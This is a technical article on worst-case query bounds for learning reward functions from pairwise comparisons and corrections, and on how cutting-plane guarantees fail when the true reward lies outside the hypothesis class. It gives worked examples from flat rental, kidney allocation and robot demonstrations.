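# Worst-case query bounds for preference learning when the true reward lies outside the hypothesis class

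## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what it means for the true reward to be outside the class

In preference learning, a branch of machine learning, a program works out what a person wants from the choices they make. In a common form, the program repeatedly asks which of two options the person prefers. It uses the answers to build a reward function (economists say utility function), which gives higher numbers to options the person prefers. Researchers have applied the idea to robot motion, the allocation of donor kidneys and the training of chatbots. Comparisons are popular because the alternatives are hard. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) point out in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people cannot reliably put a number on a robot's action, and that many cannot steer a complicated robot well enough to demonstrate a better one.

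Each comparison query takes the person's time, so much of the theory is about how few queries are enough. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues chose each question so that the answer would remove as much as possible from the set of candidate rewards, and they bounded the number of rounds needed. Cutting-plane methods from mathematical optimization work similarly, and some have a worst-case guarantee that the learner will know the reward to within a stated error after a stated number of answers, whoever the person is. These guarantees assume that the person's true reward is among the candidates. But the designer usually picks the candidates before meeting the person, and may leave the true reward out.

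### A comparison as a cut

The candidate rewards are usually weighted sums. The designer describes each option x by a list of numbers, its features, and assumes that the reward is r(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ⋯. The learner is given the features and has to estimate the weights w, which express how much the person cares about each feature.

A letting site scores flats from 0 to 1 on space, quiet and closeness to work. Flat A scores (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) and flat B scores (0.4, 0.9, 0.5), and a tenant prefers A. If the tenant's reward is a weighted sum of these scores with weights w, then w·A > w·B, or equivalently w·(A − B) > 0. Since A − B is (0.4, −0.6, 0), this means 0.4w₁ > 0.6w₂, so the weight on space is more than 1.5 times the weight on quiet. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) satisfy this, giving A a reward of 0.59 and B a reward of 0.57. The learner discards the weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which give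 A a reward of 0.49 and B a reward of 0.67.

The equation w·(A − B) = 0 describes a flat boundary through the origin of the space of weights, and the answer shows which side the true weights lie on. Each answer therefore makes a cut, which removes the half-space on the other side.

Doubling every weight doubles both rewards and changes no answer, so comparisons can reveal the proportions between the weights but not their overall size. A learner has to fix the size by convention. Bıyık and Sadigh keep the length of w at or below one. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) requires weights that are zero or positive and add up to one. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which teaches a robot safety limits through corrections such as "left" or "right", sets the weight of one feature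 to one. The last two conventions also add assumptions. Ruling out negative weights assumes that nobody wants less of any feature, and setting one weight to one assumes that this feature matters and that its sign is known.

With three features and the convention of Ge and colleagues, the possible weights form a triangle. Its corners represent tenants who care only about space, only about quiet, or only about closeness to work, and every point inside is a mixture. The tenant's first answer divides the triangle along a straight line from the closeness corner to the opposite side, leaving the 40 per cent nearest the space corner. Suppose the tenant next prefers a flat scoring (0.7, 0.5, 0.5) to one scoring (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). That answer implies that w₁ exceeds 0.8w₃, which removes the tip near the closeness corner and leaves a four-sided region covering about 30 per cent of the original triangle.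 This region is the version space, the set of all candidate weights that agree with every answer so far.

### What the guarantees assume

The whole triangle is the learner's hypothesis class, the set of reward functions it can consider. Tosh distinguishes two conditions of the classical theory in the lecture slides *Active learning*. The setting is realizable in the narrow sense if the true hypothesis belongs to the class, and noiseless if every answer is the one the true hypothesis would give. Below, "realizable" covers both conditions, because the argument needs both. If they hold, no cut can remove the true hypothesis, because it starts in the version space and agrees with every answer. A learner that shrinks the version space to a small patch then knows that the true weights are somewhere in the patch.

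A query bound is the largest number of questions a method can need, whatever the answers, provided its assumptions hold. Ge and colleagues get their bound by binary search. Their algorithm takes the axes of the version space one at a time and asks questions that roughly halve the remaining width, until the true weights are confined to a small box. For m features and an error of ε in the weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to m·log(√m/ε). For the letting site, with ε at 0.05 and exact halving, five questions along each of the triangle's two axes are enough, ten in all. Other cutting-plane methods reach comparable bounds by tracking the volume of the version space.

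In such a bound, "worst case" means the worst case among members of the hypothesis class. Tosh represents a questioning strategy as a tree that branches at each answer and has the members of the class as its leaves. The worst-case number of questions is the length of the longest path from the root to a leaf. The bound doesn't cover a tenant whose reward is outside the triangle, because that tenant has no leaf in the tree. The tenant can still answer the ten questions, and the answers will still leave a small box (or nothing at all), but the argument that placed the true reward inside the box no longer applies.

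### Three ways the assumption fails

Realizability can fail in three ways: the true weights lie outside the allowed range, the true reward is not a weighted sum of the learner's features, or the person sometimes answers against their own reward. The mildest failure is a range that is too narrow. Some tenants like a busy street under the window, so for them quiet has a negative weight. Their reward is still a weighted sum of the site's three features, but it lies outside the triangle. A learner confined to the triangle may give quiet a weight of zero and treat a busy street and a silent one as equally good. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of assumption. It reverses the sign of one measure, the distance a donor heart travels, so that more is better on all six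 of its measures. That is sensible for hearts, but it assumes in advance which direction everyone prefers. The remedy is to widen the range, and doubling the width of the starting region adds only about one question per axis to a binary search.

A wider range does not help if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the learner's features, which can happen when a feature is missing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a household robot carrying a cup. The owner keeps pushing the arm down because the cup should stay close to the table, but the robot's candidate rewards contain no term for distance to the table, so no choice of weights expresses what the owner wants. They argue that keeping a probability for each candidate does not solve this, because the robot then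 infers which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is.

Even when every relevant feature is present, the true reward can lie outside the class because the person does not simply weight the features and add them up. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donor kidney. Ten of them applied thresholds or other non-linear transformations to the features. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Four thought time on the waiting list mattered only once it reached five to ten years, having heard that patients on dialysis live that long on average. Several ignored small differences.

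A learner that makes cuts can empty its version space after two answers, even if the person answers consistently. Suppose someone thinks that having any dependents at all is worth more than two extra years of life, and that further dependents count for nothing. This person prefers a patient with one dependent to a patient with none who would gain two more years. A weighted sum fits this preference only if w(dependents) > 2·w(years). The same person prefers a patient with one dependent to a patient with two if the first would gain one more year, which requires w(years) > w(dependents). No nonnegative weights satisfy both inequalities, so the version space is empty.

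In this case the fix is easy once someone has found the cause. Adding a feature that is one for patients with dependents and zero for the rest makes the reward a weighted sum again. Xie and colleagues recommend much the same by trial and error, starting with a few features and adding more until the user is satisfied, and their algorithm can report that the true safety limit is not in its class. Bobu and colleagues give two reasons for caution about skipping this search and starting with a very rich class. Even a complex class may leave out what the person cares about, and the more a class can express, the more easily it fits each single input, so a wrong class looks like slight noise until much more data has come in. A richer class can also require more questions. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if rewards may be any function that never falls as a feature rises, then finding the option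 with the greatest total reward for just two people can take an amount of communication exponential in the number of features.

The remaining failure is a wrong answer. If a tenant in a hurry taps the wrong flat, the cut permanently removes the true weights, even though the hypothesis class contained them. This breaks realizability but is not misspecification, a term best kept for cases where no reward in the class matches the person's true one. Contradictory answers are common on hard questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same kidney-allocation comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout each time. On comparisons that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. On three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, in the larger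 of the two studies, the figure was one per cent or less. Few of the reversals look like slips of the finger, since participants in that study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in under two per cent of trials.

Those numbers are especially awkward for cutting-plane methods. An efficient question is one on which the remaining candidates disagree, but as the version space shrinks around the true weights, the person also finds such questions harder to answer. In the standard models of noisy choice, the chance of a wrong answer approaches one half as the rewards of the two options become equal. To handle this, Ge and colleagues ask each question many times and take the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, they conclude that the true weights lie near the boundary of that cut.

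Repeating a question and taking the majority answer works when errors are independent, but some are not. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew this will infer that they like walks. Similarly, a tenant who wrongly believes that flat B is next to a railway will reject it every time, and the learner needs a better model of the tenant's beliefs to correct for this. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that the true relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the models in current use. Majority votes also don't help when the learner's model is missing a feature. The owner who wants the cup near the table will give the same answer each time, and asking again only makes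 the learner more certain of an answer that it cannot represent.

### What a bound can be a bound on

Query bounds also differ in which goal they apply to. The learner may be trying to recover the weights, predict the person's future answers, or choose an option the person will like, and a method can do well at one of these and badly at another.

Ge and colleagues define the first two precisely. The error in prediction is the probability that the learned reward and the true one disagree about a pair of options drawn at random. The error in the weights is the distance between the learned w and the true w. The first can be zero while the second is large. Suppose the letting site only compares flats where one is better on space, quiet and closeness to work. Every tenant in the triangle gives the same answers, so any weights in the triangle predict them perfectly, and even a million answers don't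 help identify this tenant's weights. With pairs like these, no algorithm can guarantee accurate weights from any finite number of answers, even noiseless ones. The difficulty disappears when the learner can choose its own questions, as it does in the binary search.

Exact weights may be unnecessary. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, observe that many different weights produce the same ranking of options or the same best option, so questions designed to separate them are wasted. They instead chose questions whose answers would do most to determine the resulting behaviour, and improved on the standard method by up to 85 per cent in learning rewards that carried over to new settings. Sometimes, though, the reward itself is of interest, as in research on animal behaviour. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian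 Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a learner trying to recover the reward may ask for its precise value in situations that a learner trying to behave well already knows to avoid.

When the goal is to choose well, the natural measure is regret, which is the reward of the best available option minus the reward of the one the learner picked, summed over all rounds. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studies a map service that recommends a route and then sees which one the driver takes. The classical bounds do not limit regret in this setting, because they count the questions until some cut passes close to the true weights, and later recommendations can still be poor. The paper therefore introduces new algorithms, one of which keeps total regret over T rounds to the order of d·log T for d features.

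The heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues reports a number for each goal. Twenty-six people answered about 40 questions each, enough for the algorithm to estimate their weights to within 0.05. On ten fresh comparisons per person, the learned rewards predicted the person's answer 75.8 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent excluding pairs that participants found too close to call. An allocation policy built on the averaged weights then achieved 95 per cent of the value possible with perfect foresight. Only the accuracy on fresh comparisons tests the learned rewards against people. The 0.05 bound comes from a proof that assumes true weights exist and determine the answers, and the 95 per cent is calculated using the learned reward, so it measures how good the optimizer is.

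If the true reward is outside the class, success at one goal no longer implies success at the others. A tenant with a negative weight on quiet has true weights, but the learner cannot return them. The owner with the cup has no true weights in terms of the robot's features, so the error in the weights is undefined. Prediction and choice can still be assessed for both people, by comparing forecasts with later answers and asking how much the person likes the chosen option. But accurate prediction is only weak evidence of good choices. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts the behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time, but a machine acting on that model would supply more boring tasks.

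## How cutting planes bound the number of questions when the true reward is in the class

Unlike the binary search of Ge and colleagues, most cutting-plane methods treat all the weights together and track the volume of the version space. If every answer removes at least a fixed share of that volume, and some small region around the true weights always remains, the number of questions is bounded, because the version space cannot become smaller than a region it contains.

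### The volume argument

The learner has to cut near the middle of the version space to remove a good share of it whichever way the person answers. It picks a central point c and asks about two options that someone with weights c would like equally. This gives a central cut, meaning one whose boundary passes through c.

At the letting site, the triangle's centre of gravity is the point where all three weights are one third. Flats scoring (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) tie there. A tenant who prefers the first has a weight on space above one third, which leaves a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the original area. The opposite answer leaves 5/9. This is the most uneven split that a line through a triangle's centre of gravity can make. Splits can be somewhat more uneven in higher dimensions, but any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex body (one that contains the straight line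 between any two of its points) leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 per cent, on each side. Grünbaum proved this in 1960, and *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026) uses it in a study of convex optimization. Version spaces for weighted sums start convex and stay convex when a half-space is cut off.

Let q be the largest share of the volume that a cut can leave. After k cuts, the volume is at most qᵏ times its initial value V₀. Suppose that it also cannot fall below some minimum volume V_min. Then V_min ≤ qᵏ·V₀, and taking logarithms gives

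k ≤ ln(V₀ / V_min) / ln(1/q).

The numerator is the total shrinkage available, and the denominator is the shrinkage that each cut guarantees. In his lecture slides *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, Boyd works this out for a starting region inside a ball of radius R and a surviving region that contains a ball of radius r. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the numerator becomes d·ln(R/r). For a preference learner, d is the number of weights left free after it fixes their overall size, so the letting site, which has three features, has d = 2.

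The minimum volume needs more careful treatment than it usually gets. Cutting-plane methods come from optimization, where the target is a set of good-enough points. The algorithm stops as soon as it tests one of them, and until then every cut leaves the whole target on one side. The learner gets a weaker guarantee from the answer to a comparison. The true weights lie on the side that is kept, but the cut may remove very close weights that would have served just as well. A ball around the true weights therefore stays whole only as long as no boundary passes through it.

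Suppose a person answers plain comparisons truthfully and their true weights lie at least r inside the starting region. The formula shows only that, within the number of questions it gives, at least one question has its boundary within r of those weights, so the person is nearly indifferent between its two options.

### The price of a convenient centre

The centre of gravity, which Levin and Newman proposed independently in 1965, has the best guarantee of the practical choices, with q = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 in any number of dimensions. But according to *Convex Optimization* (2014), nobody has an efficient general procedure for finding it exactly, though a randomized algorithm can approximate it.

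It is easier to find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the version space and cut through its centre. For this method Boyd gives q = 1 − 1/d, which approaches one as the number of weights, d, rises.

The ellipsoid method takes even less computation because it doesn't track the version space exactly. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true weights, cuts it through the centre, and replaces it with the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. Each update uses one short formula, however many answers came before. But the new ellipsoid includes weights that the learner had already ruled out. In two dimensions, half a disc has 50 per cent of the disc's area, but the smallest ellipse around it has 77 per cent. For d dimensions, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote a standard lemma that the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) of the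 old volume. As *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (2016) points out, redrawing the ellipsoid adds back most of what the cut removed, so any such method needs about d steps to remove a constant fraction of the volume.

Suppose there are six free weights, the starting region is a ball of radius 1, and the small ball has radius 0.05. The starting ball has 20⁶, or 64 million, times the volume of the small one, and the natural logarithm of 64 million is 17.97. Dividing this by ln(1/q) and rounding up gives the number of cuts after which the small ball can no longer be intact.

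| Where the cut goes | Largest share left, q | q for d = 6 | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact halving of the volume | 1/2 | 0.500 | 26 |
| Centre of gravity | 1 − 1/e | 0.632 | 40 |
| Largest inscribed ellipsoid | 1 − 1/d | 0.833 | 99 |
| Ellipsoid method | e^(−1/(2(d+1))) | 0.931 | 252 |

Greater precision requires relatively few extra cuts in all four rows. Halving the small radius to 0.025 adds six cuts to the first row, about nine to the second and about 58 to the last. Doubling the number of weights from six to twelve adds more, raising the counts to 52, 79, 414 and 935, because the first two grow in proportion to d and the other two roughly with its square.

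The figure of 99 is probably too high for the inscribed ellipsoid method, because a sharper analysis of the same algorithm gives a lower count. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) lists a count proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, for both this method and the centre of gravity method, and a count proportional to d² for the ellipsoid method.

In this example, no method can guarantee weights within 0.05 of the true ones in fewer than 26 questions. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of k yes-or-no answers, so the learner has at most 2ᵏ possible outputs (the leaves of Tosh's tree). The true weights may be anywhere in the starting ball, so balls of radius 0.05 around the possible outputs must cover all of it, which takes at least 64 million of them. Twenty-five answers allow only about 34 million outputs, and 26 allow about 67 million.

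For a general error ε, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of order d·log(1/ε), which Zilberstein and colleagues also derive for pairwise comparisons. In *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) prove a bound of the same order for a subproblem of convex optimization from comparisons. The centre-of-gravity method needs only about one and a half times as many questions as exact halving, so there is little room to make the volume fall faster.

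### The analytic centre

The method in Zilberstein and colleagues' transplant study cuts through the analytic centre, the point that maximizes the product of the distances to the bounding planes. Each distance is the slack of one inequality, the amount by which a point satisfies it. Maximizing the product is the same as minimizing the sum of −log(slack), a smooth, bowl-shaped function that rises to infinity at every bounding plane.

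The analytic centre is far easier to compute than the centre of gravity. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Skaf (2008), in *Analytic Center Cutting-Plane Method*, find it by Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the function being minimised with a quadratic approximation and steps towards that approximation's minimum. The previous centre lies on or beyond the newest boundary, so the standard method can't start there, but they use a variant that can start outside the region. On a test problem with 20 variables, each new centre took about ten steps.

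In the letting site's triangle, the analytic centre also starts at one third for each weight. Suppose the tenant prefers a flat scoring (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) to one scoring (0.3, 0.7, 0.5), so that w₁ > w₂. The new analytic centre maximizes w₁·w₂·w₃·(w₁ − w₂), which puts it at about (0.59, 0.16, 0.25). The centre of gravity of the same region is (0.50, 0.17, 0.33). The two differ only because the product still includes a factor for the original constraint w₁ ≥ 0, which is now redundant because w₁ > w₂ and w₂ ≥ 0. If the learner removes that constraint, the analytic centre moves to the centre of gravity.

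The analytic centre therefore depends on the list of inequalities as well as on the shape they describe. Mitchell (2001), in *Polynomial interior point cutting plane methods*, gives the example of a square whose list contains one pair of sides 100 times. If the list for the interval from −1 to 1 contains the lower end 100 times and the upper end once, the analytic centre is at about 0.98, and a cut there may remove only one per cent of the interval. No fixed q exists, so the volume argument does not apply to the analytic centre.

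The proofs use a potential function instead. Goffin, Luo and Ye (1996), in *Complexity Analysis of an Interior Cutting Plane Method for Convex Feasibility Problems*, analysed the number of cuts that the method needs, and Boyd and colleagues give a compact proof along related lines. The potential of a version space is the smallest value of the sum of −log(slack), which is its value at the analytic centre. The proof traps this number between two bounds:

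- If a ball of radius r survives, then every slack at the middle of that ball is at least r. With 2d starting walls and k cuts, the potential is at most (2d + k)·ln(1/r). Each cut can therefore raise this ceiling by no more than ln(1/r).
- Each new cut passes through the old centre, where its slack is zero, so the centre has to move and the potential rises. The average rise per cut keeps growing, roughly as half the logarithm of k/d².

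Eventually the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so the ball can no longer lie entirely inside the remaining region. The resulting limit on the number of cuts grows roughly as d²/r², where d is the number of weights and r is the ball's radius. This is much worse than growth proportional to log(1/r). For six weights, a starting box two units wide and a ball of radius 0.05, the proof allows about 1.2 million cuts. That number reflects the proof more than the method, since in a 20-variable test the error fell by a nearly constant percentage per cut over 200 cuts.

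Atkinson and Vaidya (1995), in *A cutting plane algorithm for convex programming that uses analytic centers*, got a much better bound by deleting cuts that no longer matter. Their count is of order d·L², where L is the number of binary digits of precision. In Mitchell's account, the algorithm considers deleting a cut once its slack has doubled, and deletes it if an ellipsoid inscribed around the current centre does not come close to it. With those cuts removed, a long list of inequalities implies a small region, so the count again depends on the precision only through its logarithm.

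For a preference learner, deleting a cut means discarding an old answer. This only enlarges the set of candidates, so it never rules out the true weights. It also seems to do little harm, since keeping 60 inequalities instead of 240 made almost no difference in the test by Boyd and colleagues. But a discarded answer can no longer contradict a later one, so a learner that prunes is slightly less likely to detect that the true reward lies outside its class.

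### Small volume, large error

Zilberstein and colleagues write that analytic-centre cuts cannot guarantee a given error in the weights within any bounded number of queries. This is consistent with the theorems just described, which bound the number of cuts until a ball of a certain size no longer fits in the version space. The error in the weights depends on the diameter of the version space, the greatest distance between two of its points, and a region with almost no volume can still be very long.

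In the six-weight example, consider a box that is 0.8 across in five directions and 0.0000002 thick in the sixth. It fits inside the starting ball and has less volume than a ball of radius 0.05. Yet it contains two sets of weights that are 1.79 apart, and no two points in the starting ball are more than 2 apart. A learner can end up with such a region if its questions keep splitting the same direction. It then knows one combination of the weights very precisely and hardly anything about the other five directions. The volume bound still holds, because some boundary did pass close to the true weights.

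This problem affects every count in the table, not only the one for the analytic centre. The counts concern volume, so none of them by itself limits the error in the weights. Even 26 exact halvings could all narrow the set of possible weights in the same direction. The lower bound of 26 does apply to weight error, so a learner that matched it would have to choose the directions of its cuts well and also halve the volume.

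An analytic-centre learner can offer a check on its accuracy after the fact. If the true weights are still in the version space and its diameter has fallen to ε, every remaining candidate is within ε of them. Zilberstein and colleagues compute an upper limit on the diameter by drawing a box around the version space, and they stop when that limit is small enough. They found that the diameter can stop shrinking when they aim for high accuracy. The binary search of Ge and colleagues avoids this problem by halving widths directly, and the number of questions it asks is close to the lower bound.

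Another approach keeps the volume argument but stops thin directions from distorting it. Researchers developed it for contextual search, in which the learner does not choose the direction of its questions. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rental platform. The platform sees an apartment's features, sets a price, and learns only whether the customer's value, a weighted sum of the features, was at least that high. An ellipsoid algorithm for this problem makes a guess that is off by more than ε in at most on the order of d²·log(d/ε) rounds.

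*Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* reduces the bound to order d·log(d/ε) with the Projected Volume algorithm, which keeps a list of directions in which the version space is thin. When the version space becomes thin enough in a new direction, the algorithm adds that direction to the list and replaces the version space with a cylinder. It forms the cylinder by projecting the version space onto the remaining directions and extending the projection straight along the thin ones. From then on, it measures progress by the volume of the projection.

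In the box example, the shadow is a five-dimensional cube with sides of 0.8 and a volume of 0.33, so by this measure the learner still has most of its work to do. Further cuts across the thin direction would not count as progress. The proof must show that making cylinders adds back only a little volume, and that the shadow's volume falls exponentially between these steps. Each direction can join the list only once. If the learner can choose its own questions and keeps asking about whatever is still wide, every direction ends up thin, which does limit the diameter.

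### Learning a reward from the person's objections

Volume arguments need a region that no cut removes, and plain comparisons do not provide one. Amin and colleagues obtain such a region by letting the person object only when something is clearly wrong. Their agent works for one person on a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward R, such as points for completing a parallel park. The person also has an unknown reward θ* that stays the same in every task and covers things like courtesy to other drivers. The person's total reward is R + θ*. An agent that considered only R might park perfectly but box in the neighbouring cars.

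They describe each policy, or way of behaving, by a list x of the share of time it spends in each state of the world, with later moments counting for less. The value of a policy is then (θ* + R)·x, a weighted sum like the rewards in the earlier examples. The agent starts with the assumption that every component of θ* is between −1 and 1, and draws the smallest ellipsoid around that box. In each round:

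1. The agent takes the centre c of its ellipsoid as its guess and proposes the policy that would be best if the person's reward were c.
2. If the policy falls short of the best one by no more than ε, the person accepts it and the agent learns nothing.
3. Otherwise the round counts as a mistake. The person demonstrates the best policy, and the agent cuts its ellipsoid through c and draws a new one around the half that agrees with the demonstration.

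Write x for the agent's policy and x* for the person's. The person objected, so (θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε. The agent thought its own policy at least as good, so (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting removes the task reward and leaves

(θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The true reward θ* is therefore on the side that the agent keeps, with (θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε. Any reward θ that the agent discards has (θ − c)·(x* − x) < 0, so (θ* − θ)·(x* − x) > ε. The shares of time in x and x* each add up to at most one, so θ and θ* differ by more than ε/2 in at least one component. No mistake therefore removes any reward in the small box around θ* where every component is within ε/2 of that of θ*.

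The rest is the volume argument. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. The surviving box always contains a ball of radius ε/4, even if θ* is in a corner of the starting region and most of the box sticks out. Each mistake shrinks the volume by the factor in the last row of the table. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε),

which is of order d²·log(d/ε). For six weights and ε = 0.05 it comes to 443.

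This bounds the number of mistakes, however many tasks the agent completes. The agent may complete thousands of tasks between two objections, and an adversary may pick the tasks. Amin and colleagues prove that such an adversary can force any algorithm to make on the order of d·log(1/ε) mistakes. Their adversary goes through the components of θ* one by one and sets each task reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. A full pass causes about d/2 mistakes and halves the uncertainty in each component, and the adversary can make about log(1/ε) passes.

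The agent does far better if it can choose the tasks, because it can design a world in which the person decides, separately in each state, whether to stay or move to a reference state worth zero. One demonstration reveals whether θ* + R is positive in each state, and by adjusting R the agent runs a binary search on all the components at once. Five demonstrations determine every component to within 0.05, however many states there are. The lower bound for yes-or-no questions doesn't apply, because a single demonstration answers one such question per state.

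An agent can make few mistakes without knowing θ*. If the same task comes up every day, the agent copies the first demonstration, never errs again and learns nothing more. The centre is guaranteed to be within ε of θ* in every component only if no possible task could cause another mistake.

The bound grows in two extensions of this setting. In practice a person demonstrates one run of a task, which chance may have affected, rather than the exact shares of time. Amin and colleagues therefore average over batches of mistakes before each cut, which raises the bound to order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) adapts the ellipsoid method to rewards that depend on context, as when a doctor sets different goals for patients of different ages. The learner then needs a weight for every pairing of a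 patient characteristic with a feature. With ten of each, there are 100 weights, and the multiplier 2d(d + 1) is 20,200, compared with 84 for six weights.

### The step that needs the true reward

Nearly all of the proof by Amin and colleagues applies to any agent that receives objections. The ellipsoid shrinks after every mistake, whatever the person wants. The proof uses the true reward, θ*, to set a lower bound on the ellipsoid's volume. This bound, V_min, is the volume of the part of a small box around θ* that lies inside the starting region. If θ* is in that region, this part has a known minimum size. If θ* is well outside, the overlap is empty, V_min is zero, and the formula gives no limit on the number of mistakes.

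The algorithm starts from a ball of radius √d, which contains the box of allowed rewards and touches it only at the corners. With six weights, the radius is about 2.45. A person whose reward has weight 1.5 on one state and zero on the rest is outside the box but well inside the ball, so the floor still holds for them.

*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) has the same step in a separate lemma. Its robot learns from nudges such as "go left", each of which gives a cut, and the lemma is that the true weights remain in the search region after every correction. This assumes that the true weights were in the region at the start, which the paper ensures by making the initial limits on each weight large enough. Larger limits help only if the person's reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features, because otherwise no true weights θ* exist.

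Mitchell observes that these analyses are typically proofs by contradiction, so if the algorithm makes more cuts than the bound allows, the target set must be empty and the algorithm can stop. The version of Atkinson and Vaidya's algorithm in his survey uses this as an explicit stopping rule. Similarly, the 444th mistake by the agent with six weights would prove that no reward in its class accounts for the person's objections.

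That proof would not identify the cause. The range of weights could be too narrow, a feature could be missing, or the person could have objected once by accident. Staying under 443 mistakes would not confirm that the class contains the true reward either, since an agent with easy tasks makes few mistakes whatever its estimate of the reward.

A single objection can also reveal that the true reward is outside the class, well before the count runs out. Suppose the household robot, whose features omit the cup's distance to the table, carries the cup too high, and the owner demonstrates a lower path with the same feature values. Then x* − x is zero, and the inequality (θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε becomes 0 > ε, which is false, so this one objection refutes the class. An agent that applies the update rule without checking for this case makes a cut that removes nothing, and it repeats the mistake the next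 day.

With plain comparisons, the learner may get no such signal. A central cut passes through the interior of the version space, so some candidates remain whichever answer the person gives. A learner that asks only central questions never runs out of candidates, even if the person answers at random, and the volume still shrinks at the guaranteed rate. In the kidney example in the previous section, two answers emptied the version space only because all the remaining candidates agreed on the second question. An efficient learner has no reason to ask such a question.

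Refuting the assumption that the true reward is in the class requires margins, and the objections in Amin and colleagues' setting provide them. A survey could get something similar by letting people answer "too close to call". In the six-weight example, forty cuts through the centre of gravity must include at least one whose boundary is within 0.05 of the true weights, provided those weights exist and are not right at the edge of the starting ball. If someone finds all forty choices clear, meaning that no boundary is that close, they do not have a reward of the kind the learner is looking for.

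## A two-feature example in which the learner converges to a wrong reward

Suppose the letting site scores flats on only two features, space (x₁) and quiet (x₂), each from 0 to 1. It assumes that a tenant's reward is

r = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

for some w between 0 and 1, so the version space is always an interval. The tenant's true reward is x₁·x₂. A roomy flat beside a motorway is nearly worthless to this tenant, and so is a silent cupboard. The tenant never slips, never has a change of heart, and cares about nothing that the site fails to record. But no value of w turns a sum into a product.

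Real preferences can have this form. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts more weight on a kidney patient's dependents if the patient is young. That person's reward contains a product of two features, which a plain weighted sum does not include.

### What the site's questions measure

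The site finds w by bisection. To test whether w exceeds some value t, it takes a starting flat B = (b₁, b₂) and offers to swap it for B + s(1 − t, −t), where s is small. The new flat has slightly more space and slightly less quiet. If the tenant's reward were a weighted sum, the swap would change it by

w·s(1 − t) − (1 − w)·s·t = s(w − t),

so the tenant would accept if w > t and refuse if w < t. The starting flat has cancelled out. If the site's assumption is right, any B will do.

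The same swap changes the tenant's true reward by

(b₁ + s(1 − t))(b₂ − st) − b₁b₂ = s[b₂ − t(b₁ + b₂) − s·t(1 − t)].

For small s the last term is negligible, and the tenant accepts whenever t is below b₂/(b₁ + b₂). A weighted-sum tenant with w = b₂/(b₁ + b₂) would give the same answers. Answers given from a roomy flat, B = (0.8, 0.2), therefore fit w = 0.2, while those given from a quiet flat, B = (0.2, 0.8), fit w = 0.8.

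Each value is correct near its own starting flat. Someone in the roomy flat has plenty of space but little quiet, so a little more quiet is worth four times as much to them as the same amount of extra space. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, and for a weighted sum it is the same everywhere. Miettinen, in a thesis on decisions with several objectives, describes a method by Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg that elicits these rates at the current option, moves towards a better one and repeats. One round is enough if the reward is a weighted sum, and the letting site stops after one round because it assumes this.

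The table shows four runs of seven questions with s = 0.01. Each question tests the middle of the interval that remains.

| Starting flat | Does the tenant accept? | Range left for w | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomy every time | no, no, yes, yes, no, no, yes | 0.195 to 0.203 | 18% |
| Quiet every time | yes, yes, no, no, yes, yes, no | 0.797 to 0.805 | 18% |
| Alternating, roomy first | no, yes, no, yes, no, yes, no | 0.328 to 0.336 | 12.5% |
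| Alternating, quiet first | yes, no, yes, no, yes, no, yes | 0.664 to 0.672 | 12.5% |

In the alternating runs, every test value lies between 0.2 and 0.8. In that range the tenant always refuses the exchange at the roomy flat and always accepts it at the quiet one. The interval therefore converges to 1/3 or 2/3, depending on which flat came first, and neither value is the tenant's rate of exchange at either flat.

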